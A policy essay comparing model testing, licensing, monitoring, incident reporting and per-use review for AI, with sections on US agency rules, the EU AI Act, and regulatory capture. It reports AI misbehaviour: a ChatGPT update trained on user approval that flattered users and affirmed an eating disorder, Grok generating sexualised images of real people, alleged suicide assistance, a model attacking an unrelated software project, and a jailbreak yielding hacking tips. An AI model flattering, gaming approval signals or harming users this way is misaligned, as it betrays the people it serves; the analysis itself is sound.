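Measuring how many errors the staff catch takes fairly little work. The reviewer could plant 100 known errors among ordinary cases. If caseworkers in the second office caught 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be about 13% to 29%, so between 142 and 173 of the 200 monthly errors would get through. If caseworkers in the first office caught 90, roughly 11 to 35 would get through. The test would easily distinguish the two offices, provided that the planted errors resemble real ones and the staff don't know which cases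 are tests. The reviewer should repeat the test later, because people who rarely see a mistake tend to stop looking for one.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is *AI safety is not a model property*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, safety questions "cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone".

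Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

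This argument is convincing as a case against relying on a model's refusals, but it gives weaker support for reviewing each use, because phishers won't submit their plans for approval. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend defences where attacks arrive, such as email scanners. They also want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers can do, which is close to how Britain's NCSC used the Zero Energy results.

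Another of their examples is less convincing now. They argued that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. UK AISI's later trial with novices suggests that models can now help people plan that work.

The case for review is much stronger for accidents. To assess these risks, the engineer Heidy Khlaaf, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as on motorways in dry weather. Engineers can then list what could go wrong under those conditions and collect evidence that their precautions work, which they call assurance. A general-purpose model has no such domain until it is put to a specific use. The benefits agency could define one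 for its own integration, and claims in languages it had never tested would fall outside that domain.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating AI in three layers: its capabilities, how people interact with it, and its effects on wider society. The paper describes capability tests as the main current approach. For the benefits agency, the first layer would cover whether the model reads medical reports correctly, and the second whether caseworkers notice when it doesn't. The third might cover whether sick people give up claiming. A review of one office would probably miss some wider effects, such as several agencies rejecting the same people because they all use the same model.

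Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This seems right, and the two sides disagree mostly about emphasis, since Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that testing and training models was not useless.

### The rules for American agencies

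The US government has written something close to a full review procedure, but only for its own use of AI. The White House's budget office, OMB, issued the current rules in April 2025. They replaced a Biden memo and kept many of its safeguards.

Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB lists many uses that it presumes are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, benefit claims, federal hiring and the identification of criminal suspects.

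Before deploying a high-impact use, an agency has to run tests that reflect what it expects to happen in practice. If it has no access to the model's code or data, it can query the model and study its outputs. It must also write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

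The other requirements are monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal and a channel for feedback from users and the public. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the AI. Agencies must also plan to reassess the AI after major changes, which OMB says include changes in setting or purpose as well as in software.

Small, short pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from these requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, so nobody outside it has to approve anything.

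### Did the agencies comply?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in the 2025 inventories, including 445 that agencies had labelled high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies published those inventories before the deadline, so the figure measures how unprepared they were at that point rather than how many eventually complied.

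Around the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopy results, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from some uses, which freed those uses from the requirements. Five departments had published no update, including the Commerce Department, which runs the government's model-testing centre.

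The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was one of the five. It published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes odd changes in it. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified a licence-plate tool as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2025. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.

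Other agencies had trouble with more basic steps. The IRS had not assessed the risks of some of its AI uses, according to a report covered in Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026). The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. By September its inspector general was calling for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

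Much of the trouble comes from the words "principal basis". Agencies presumed 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they weren't, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants would generally not be high-impact either. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic supplies the decision's "own justification", as quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

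That is reasonable if the official really does so. But in the second benefits office, a caseworker approves every decision and still misses 80% of the errors. An agency should have to measure how well its staff catch errors before it relies on them for an exemption. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden rules, suggested to FedScoop the simpler question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade, though it would cover many more uses.

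There is little evidence of how much harm the rules have prevented. ICE retired a tool that scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and another that screened résumés. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether a review led to either decision. So far, the rules have most clearly affected disclosure, which is patchy but lets outsiders notice when a safeguard disappears from the record.

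### Europe's rights assessments

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea beyond government. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers will have to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to a regulator, but don't need its permission to use the system.

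The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so nobody can judge compliance yet. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparation by national governments. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), puts more weight on pressure from industry and Germany. It also warns that organisations may refer to their existing data-protection assessments and end up considering only privacy. The benefits agency, for example, could protect the medical files carefully but overlook the wrongly refused claims.

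The delay may not be enough. The EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found that many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce its risks systematically. Its report drew on 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But the interviewees were suppliers, users and experts in sensitive fields such as policing and asylum, who should have been better prepared than most.

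### AI in medical devices

Medical regulators have the most experience of approving AI for a particular purpose. The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and judges it against that intended use. By 2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Most reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA's clearance of such a device is therefore much weaker evidence of safety and effectiveness than its approval of a new drug.

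The FDA also has a partial answer to the problem of frequent updates. Since 2022, American law has let it approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker states what it will change and how it will test the result, and can then make those changes without a new application.

However, the FDA reviews the maker's product, not each hospital that installs it. Software that reads scans well in a study may do worse in a hospital with older scanners, or one where a single radiologist covers the night shift. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from the device rules if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Like OPM's advice on hiring, this exemption depends on busy people actually doing the review.

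A second review by the hospital could fill this gap. OMB already requires something similar in federal hospitals because it presumes that a device's medical functions are high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs therefore has to consider its own patients and staff even when the FDA has cleared the device.

### Dangers that no approved use contains

The main objection to relying on this kind of review is that some dangers exist wherever the model is used. Approving a bank's use of a model for complaints would not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the bank. Rules that treat AI like an ordinary product can also miss dangers that arise while a company is building it, a concern reflected in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023). Tests of the model and controls on its developer are better tools for addressing the risk that a model will help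 someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

Review can still limit what an approved model does by accident. For example, a bank's reviewer who knew that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked an unrelated software project could insist that the complaints model have no access to the open internet. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches, so that reviewers can use testers' reports of what a model might do when deciding what it may access. The combination would work better if UK AISI shared more of its detailed results with the people who need them.

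Nobody could review every use of a general-purpose model, but governments can require review only when the stakes are high enough, such as for deciding benefit claims but not for summarising meeting notes. The federal figures suggest that this would be manageable. If a review took one person two weeks, the 445 high-impact uses would take about 19 people a year, while all 3,600 uses would take more than 150. The true number of high-impact uses is probably higher, given how agencies have applied the label, but it would have to be several times higher to overwhelm 41 agencies.

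Private companies have far more uses than the government does, so reviewers would have to share work. OMB tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. If 500 clinics used the same tool in the same way, they could share most of a review and check only what differed locally, such as how often their own staff caught mistakes.

Existing regulators could do much of this review. A medical regulator knows what a dosing error can do, and a banking regulator can already punish a bank for treating customers badly. But they may lack people who understand AI. Officials from five federal agencies told GAO, Congress's auditor, that access to experts, early testing and continuous evaluation were among the main difficulties in buying AI.

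### Why this tool received less attention

Governments wrote rules for some uses of AI, including those in federal agencies and medical devices. But the new institutes in London and Washington spent little of their visible effort on such uses. UK AISI would have had to review integrations in hospitals, banks and benefits offices, and the AI companies' promises of access did not cover those places.

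Responsibility is also divided between the developer and the organisation that uses the model, and neither sees the whole arrangement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) asked whether the developer, the buyer or the regulator should carry out assessments. Britain leaves most AI to existing regulators, so no single agency has to count the reviews, compare them or notice that a sector has none.

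Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people hold on to the idea of a safe model because it would be convenient. Companies would know when they could release a model, and everyone would know whom to blame if it failed. Reviewing each use of a model is less convenient, because the result for one benefits office may not hold for the next, and a minister can't easily combine thousands of local findings into a single figure for Parliament.

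Governments also want their own staff to use more AI, which makes them less eager to examine each use. OPM wrote its memo partly to encourage agencies it considered "overly cautious", and warned that failing to adopt AI might be making federal hiring slower and worse. Under OMB's rules, the official who accepts the risk of a new tool usually works for the agency that hopes to save money with it.

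## Which known failures would each approach have caught?

Six recent cases can help compare testing, licensing, monitoring, incident reporting and review of each use. They were chosen because they differ from one another, not because they are typical, so they can show what kinds of failure an approach might catch but not how often it would succeed.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

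OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. No test measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

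This happened partly because OpenAI had begun to reward the model in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

The first sign of trouble was therefore the testers' doubts before release. After two days of watching how people used the update, OpenAI was sure by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

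Only OpenAI could have done this, because government testers would probably never have received the update. Their agreements concerned major new models, and OpenAI had thought this change too subtle to announce. The company's later explanation reminded Willison (2025), a software developer, of "a good outage postmortem". OpenAI chose to publish it, whereas an incident regime would try to get such an explanation from every company.

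### The sexualised images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok as a general-purpose chatbot. Musk's social network X then built a version into its site, which gave Grok's image generator a much wider audience, as the law firm CMS points out in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* In late December 2025, many people began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. They could make the request in a public reply to someone's picture, and the result would appear underneath.

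It is unclear what xAI or X tested before adding this feature, but they had been warned about the general danger. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video generator produced topless clips of a famous singer, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

AI Forensics, an outside research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, published between 25 December and 1 January, to see what images people were making. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

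X and xAI could have restricted the feature at any time. *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints* (Parkin, 2026) reports that the chatbot wrote in early January that it had "identified lapses in safeguards". The chatbot's statement is poor evidence of what anyone at the company knew, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence whether or not it is true.

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, warned that "if X cannot control Grok, we will", quoted in The Star's *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery* (2026). By 15 January X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued to investigate. The timing suggests official pressure helped, though X was also facing a public backlash in many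 countries.

Ofcom had legal powers that UK AISI lacks. It set out to establish, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service (SCL, *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, 2026). British law therefore already required something close to deployment-context review for this feature.

### The harms alleged in lawsuits against OpenAI

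In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

More families sued, and then states did. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight other states followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

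These are all allegations, but OpenAI's own statements show what its tests covered. In its account of the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that it tested answers to questions about suicide and health before launches. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but in spring 2025 their work was not yet part of the launch process. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of single questions would miss that weakness.

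If the allegations are true, the problem was first visible in users' conversations. A family might discover one of these conversations, usually too late, but only OpenAI could look for a pattern across all its users. The company introduced parental controls in September 2025 and said a month later that it would test for emotional reliance before future releases. It is unclear how much harm these changes have prevented.

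### The hijacking of Binance's own AI tool

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a fake company, this engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware.

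On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems of two wallet engineers. They also found a digital key that let them run their own software on Binance's servers (Radar Digital, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, 2026). Nine days later they used this access to reach the service that authorises transactions. The theft lasted almost four hours, partly because suspending withdrawals did not cancel permissions the attackers had already created.

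It is unclear which model the AI tool used, or what Binance checked before giving the tool to staff. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Yi He, one of the exchange's chief executives, said in late November that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He also said overly broad access might be connected to the theft, but that Binance had not established the final technical cause.

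If the permissions were to blame, Binance could have seen the weakness on the day it granted them. After 20 October it had nine more days to notice that someone was misusing the tool. Nobody outside the company could have done either. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and the affected wallet systems, and it plans audits by three outside security companies. By early November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, less than half of the total.

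### The six cases compared

The other two cases are the cyber abilities that UK AISI measured in 2026 and the weakness that Amazon reported in Fable 5's safeguards. In both, testing or a warning about a model's abilities mattered most.

The ratings below assume that each approach is reasonably well run, which most existing versions are not. "Likely" means someone able to act would probably have learned of the problem in time to prevent or limit the harm. "Licensing" means requiring a licence to release a model.

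| Case | Testing before release | Licensing | Monitoring after release | Incident reporting | Review of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | Possible: some testers had doubts, but no test measured it | Unlikely: a change of tone would probably not need a new licence | Likely: the problem was clear within days | Unlikely: OpenAI reversed the update before most reports would be due | Possible: a review of ChatGPT as a source of personal advice might have asked about it |
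| Grok images | Likely: a few requests to undress someone would reveal it | Possible: only if the licence covered new features | Likely: the images were public | Possible: victims could report it, but only after the images had spread | Likely: the feature let strangers target anyone who posted a photo |
| Alleged harm to ChatGPT users | Possible: long simulated conversations might show safeguards weakening | Possible: only if the licence required such tests | Likely: OpenAI could look for patterns across conversations | Possible: a family could report one death without knowing of others | Possible: a reviewer would ask about children and people in distress |
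| Binance's AI tool | Unlikely: the suspected fault was in the access Binance gave | Unlikely: a licence for the model would not cover Binance's permissions | Possible: logs might have shown the misuse during those nine days | Unlikely: the June infection did not involve the tool | Likely: a reviewer would ask what the tool could reach |
| Cyber abilities in 2026 | Likely: UK AISI measured them | Likely: officials would require similar tests | Possible: attempted misuse would reveal them later | Unlikely: a report would normally follow an attack | Unlikely: attackers do not ask for approval |
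| Fable 5's safeguards | Possible: official testers missed the weakness | Possible: officials would have relied on similar tests | Likely: Amazon found it within days of launch | Possible: only if the rules covered weaknesses that had harmed nobody | Unlikely: the weakness did not depend on one customer's setup |

### Ratings that people could dispute

Someone could reasonably change the testing rating for ChatGPT's flattery to "likely", because testers did notice something. Testers could also have measured it, since AI researchers had published tests for sycophancy by 2023. But OpenAI's numbers were encouraging, and the evidence against the update was a few people's impressions. A government tester without a veto could only have added another opinion, and a licensing official with the same evidence might well have approved the update.

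Almost any competent tester would have thought to ask Grok for sexualised images, so xAI may have known about the risk and accepted it. If so, a voluntary test would have changed little. British testers also faced a legal obstacle in checking for sexualised images of children, because creating them is a crime even when the purpose is to test a model. In November 2025 ministers proposed changing the law to let authorised testers check for this material.

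The "likely" rating for monitoring in the ChatGPT lawsuits refers to spotting a pattern, which is much easier than recognising one person in danger. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal intent. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so nearly nine in 10 alerts would be false. Calling the police or a parent each time would be intolerable. The company could still use such a detector to check whether a new version of the model was responding worse than the old one.

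People are most likely to disagree about whether AI was the problem at all in the Binance case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said of the attack's other steps that "none of it required a model". On this view, Binance needed an ordinary audit of who had access to what. That is fair, but a good review of the AI tool would have included the same audit.

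The rating for model testing depends on how the attackers used the tool. If they tricked the model with hidden instructions, a test of its resistance to such tricks might have helped, and the rating should change from "unlikely" to "possible". If they used access that the second engineer already had, a better model would have made little difference. It is not publicly known which happened.

The "likely" rating for review may also be too generous to Binance. The company was loosening permissions to get staff to use more AI, and a reviewer working for the same managers would have been under pressure to agree. American agencies had a similar conflict of interest when they decided which of their own uses counted as high-impact.

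People disagree about whether the Fable 5 case involved a serious failure. If Anthropic is right that it did not, the official testers missed something minor, and the government's reaction was the more damaging mistake.

### The danger of hindsight

Because it is easy to design the right test for a failure that has already happened, a fairer check is whether anyone had described the danger beforehand. OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and The Verge had written about Grok four months before the worst of the images. In October 2024, a mother had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, over her son's suicide. Security specialists have warned about overly broad permissions for decades. These failures were therefore broadly foreseeable, which makes the higher ratings more credible. But Anthropic's auditing had given no warning of how Mythos 5 would behave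 in July 2026, and a list of likely failures written that spring might well have omitted that behavior.

Even a real warning looks clearer in hindsight. OpenAI's testers may also have thought that other updates felt slightly off, and those updates may have caused no trouble. Without knowing how often this happened, nobody can say whether it would be sensible to stop every launch that feels slightly off to testers.

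Looking only at known failures also understates how much testing catches, because a fault that testers find in time rarely becomes a scandal. If criminals had found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before CAISI did, the episode would probably be in the table as a failure that testing had missed.

The same problem affects monitoring and review, but for a different reason. A flood of sexualised images or a $6.3 billion theft makes the news, but a benefits office that wrongly refuses a few dozen claims each month may not. Monitoring and review are best placed to find failures like these wrongful refusals, which hardly anyone outside the office would know to look for.

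## Did AI companies' view of risk lead governments to choose testing?

The institutes in London and Washington were set up to look for dangerous abilities in new models rather than harms such as wrongly refused benefit claims. AI companies had worried about those abilities first, and critics suspect that officials adopted the companies' worries along with their methods.

### What cognitive capture means

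In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter attributed part of the US Federal Reserve's response to the financial panic to "cognitive regulatory capture", by which he meant that officials were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they oversaw. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that this can happen because officials are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. In one of Kwak's examples, an employee of a large bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for one of the staff visiting from a new consumer protection agency in 2010.

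Suppose an official has to choose between testing models and collecting incident reports. Under cognitive capture, the official sincerely thinks testing is best for the public, but largely because people at AI companies do. This differs from lobbying, in which a company sends someone to argue for testing and the official can give in without being persuaded. It also differs from having worked at the company or hoping to work there later, which can bias the official's decision but doesn't show what the official believes. Finally, an official who asks the company's engineers which tests work, checks their answers with outsiders and changes course if they prove wrong is justifiably relying on expertise.

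In practice, reliance on expertise is hard to distinguish from regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack knowledge turn to those who have it, and that large technology companies are "not disinterested".

Cognitive capture explains the choice of testing only if the companies' view of risk favoured testing, officials absorbed that view through contact with the companies rather than from evidence, and officials would probably have chosen something else without that contact. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter test for capture in general. Anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest was, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and helped cause it. Buiter's kind of capture needs no intent, so it could fail that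 test and still matter. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove, because people form beliefs for several reasons at once.

### Signs that officials adopted the companies' view

When the British taskforce began in April 2023, its name used the term "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined. That July, Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The word "frontier" draws attention to the newest and most capable models, which only a few companies make, and away from problems such as a benefits office using a two-year-old model badly.

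The timing of the British change of plan also suggests that the companies may have influenced it. The government announced the funding in April, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, and in a June speech he described the money as being for safety. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio were giving similar warnings in May, so the meeting may not have been decisive.

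The companies' and governments' lists of risks also overlap. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 and OpenAI's of December 2023 both covered weapons and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's also covered cyberattacks and persuasion. UK AISI's first published tests covered all of these except persuasion. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that the usual priorities overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, and connects those priorities partly to company-led initiatives.

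The overlap on weapons and cyberattack is weak evidence that companies influenced governments, because security agencies would have worried about both anyway. The overlap on self-replication is stronger evidence, because officials probably got the idea from people already testing for it. But some of those people worked outside the companies, including at ARC Evals, which ran the early tests and was part of a nonprofit. Officials may have adopted the views of a small community of safety researchers, inside and outside the companies, who had also persuaded the companies.

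Many of the institute's early staff and advisers came from that community. Kwak's point about group identity is relevant to how the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself. It called itself "a start-up inside government", and one of its core goals was to give its researchers the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. All this helped it recruit, but people who compare themselves with OpenAI's staff and work in the same city will probably come to share some of their assumptions.

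Testers' dependence on companies for access is weaker evidence than it first appears that the companies' view of risk influenced governments. A tester who softened a report to keep access would be giving in to pressure, and might do so knowingly, without sharing the company's view. Dependence could still narrow what officials think to ask, since the companies had promised access to models.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly about the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way the industry influenced policy. One expert thought companies' own safety policies and their promises to the White House had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer compared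 debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics, which "just feels like you're losing". An expert at a British think tank worried that a political question had become a technical one, leaving out groups with a stake in the answer.

Some safety researchers outside the companies had doubts about the method itself. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that many assumptions behind AI evaluations cannot yet be justified well, including the assumption that testers have thought of all the important threats. Officials relied on testing anyway, perhaps because they deferred to the companies, or perhaps just because an imperfect test seemed better than none.

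### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, a critic of the British programme, knows it well because she led the taskforce's partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits. Her method for evaluating Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code, is now standard across AI labs, according to the profile *Heidy Khlaaf* from the AI Now Institute, where she became chief AI scientist.

When UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, Khlaaf warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear military AI systems before they were ready. In the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), she wrote that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". UK AISI depends on such partnerships for access to unreleased models.

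Two months later, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that AI companies and allied safety groups had taken over the decision about how much risk society should accept. It contrasted them with Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Starr also proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, so that everyone could argue about the same number. Neither Britain nor the United States has set such a limit for frontier models.

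Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the AI industry of "safety revisionism", meaning that it borrows terms such as "red-teaming" from older fields and weakens them. Their paper is mostly about military AI, but their complaint about who sets the limits applies more widely. The AI Security Institute sensibly refuses to certify any model as safe, but this leaves each company to decide how much danger is acceptable.

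Khlaaf's views seem to have changed less than her move to a new job might suggest. In 2023, while at Trail of Bits, she was already arguing that engineers can't properly assess a general-purpose model until someone defines its use. She later also argued that industry had too much influence over the people doing the assessing. Still, the views of one critic who left are weak evidence of what the people who stayed believe.

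### Evidence against capture

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks. Some said companies were pushing for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general-purpose models. Companies with that preference are very unlikely to have come up with the idea of an institute devoted to testing models.

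Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are more worried. They list 27 mechanisms of capture, including "government adopting industry framing", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture takes place, and their results show how hard capture is to recognise. Two people read each article separately. Before discussing their answers, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and had none in common for 35. The argument in defence of capture that the researchers recorded most often was that regulation stifles innovation, which is a reason to do nothing rather than to test.

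Security agencies had their own reasons to want tests. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join to protect the environment and so are harder for polluters to win over. Similarly, GCHQ, whose director advised the taskforce, had a mission long before it had contact with AI companies.

The companies also did not always act as if governments had adopted their plan. MPs reported in 2024 that some developers had not given UK AISI their models before release. The institute has also published many results that companies would rather not see. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in only about six hours. The institute even published a report on its own agents' attacks on real people.

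These results show some independence from the companies' commercial interests, but less from their view of risk. A broken safeguard embarrasses OpenAI, but OpenAI agrees that testers should attack safeguards. Repeated government findings about harms that companies prefer not to discuss would be better evidence against cognitive capture. UK AISI had a programme on societal impacts, but its first published results did not cover it.

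The strongest evidence against capture may be that companies asked for more regulation than they got. Sam Altman proposed licensing in 2023, and neither government adopted it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development in September 2026. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If officials had fully adopted the companies' view of the danger, they would presumably have done more about it. But Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so officials may have been responding to what they heard in meetings.

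### The replacement of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Before Burns had finished the formalities of joining, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

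Nobody in the department has confirmed a political motive, though one is easy to imagine because Anthropic was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. If Burns's background was the problem, it had become a liability, the opposite of what Kwak's theory of status would predict. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October lawmakers and White House officials saw AI leaders as a serious political liability. The companies probably had more prestige in 2023, when governments settled on testing.

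CAISI's work barely changed after the department dropped Burns, an industry insider. Within two weeks of the news, CAISI had announced testing agreements with three more companies.

### Opposite fears of capture

David Sacks called Dario Amodei's plan for binding rules "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, the argument was that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but start-ups can't. Sacks added that the plan would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

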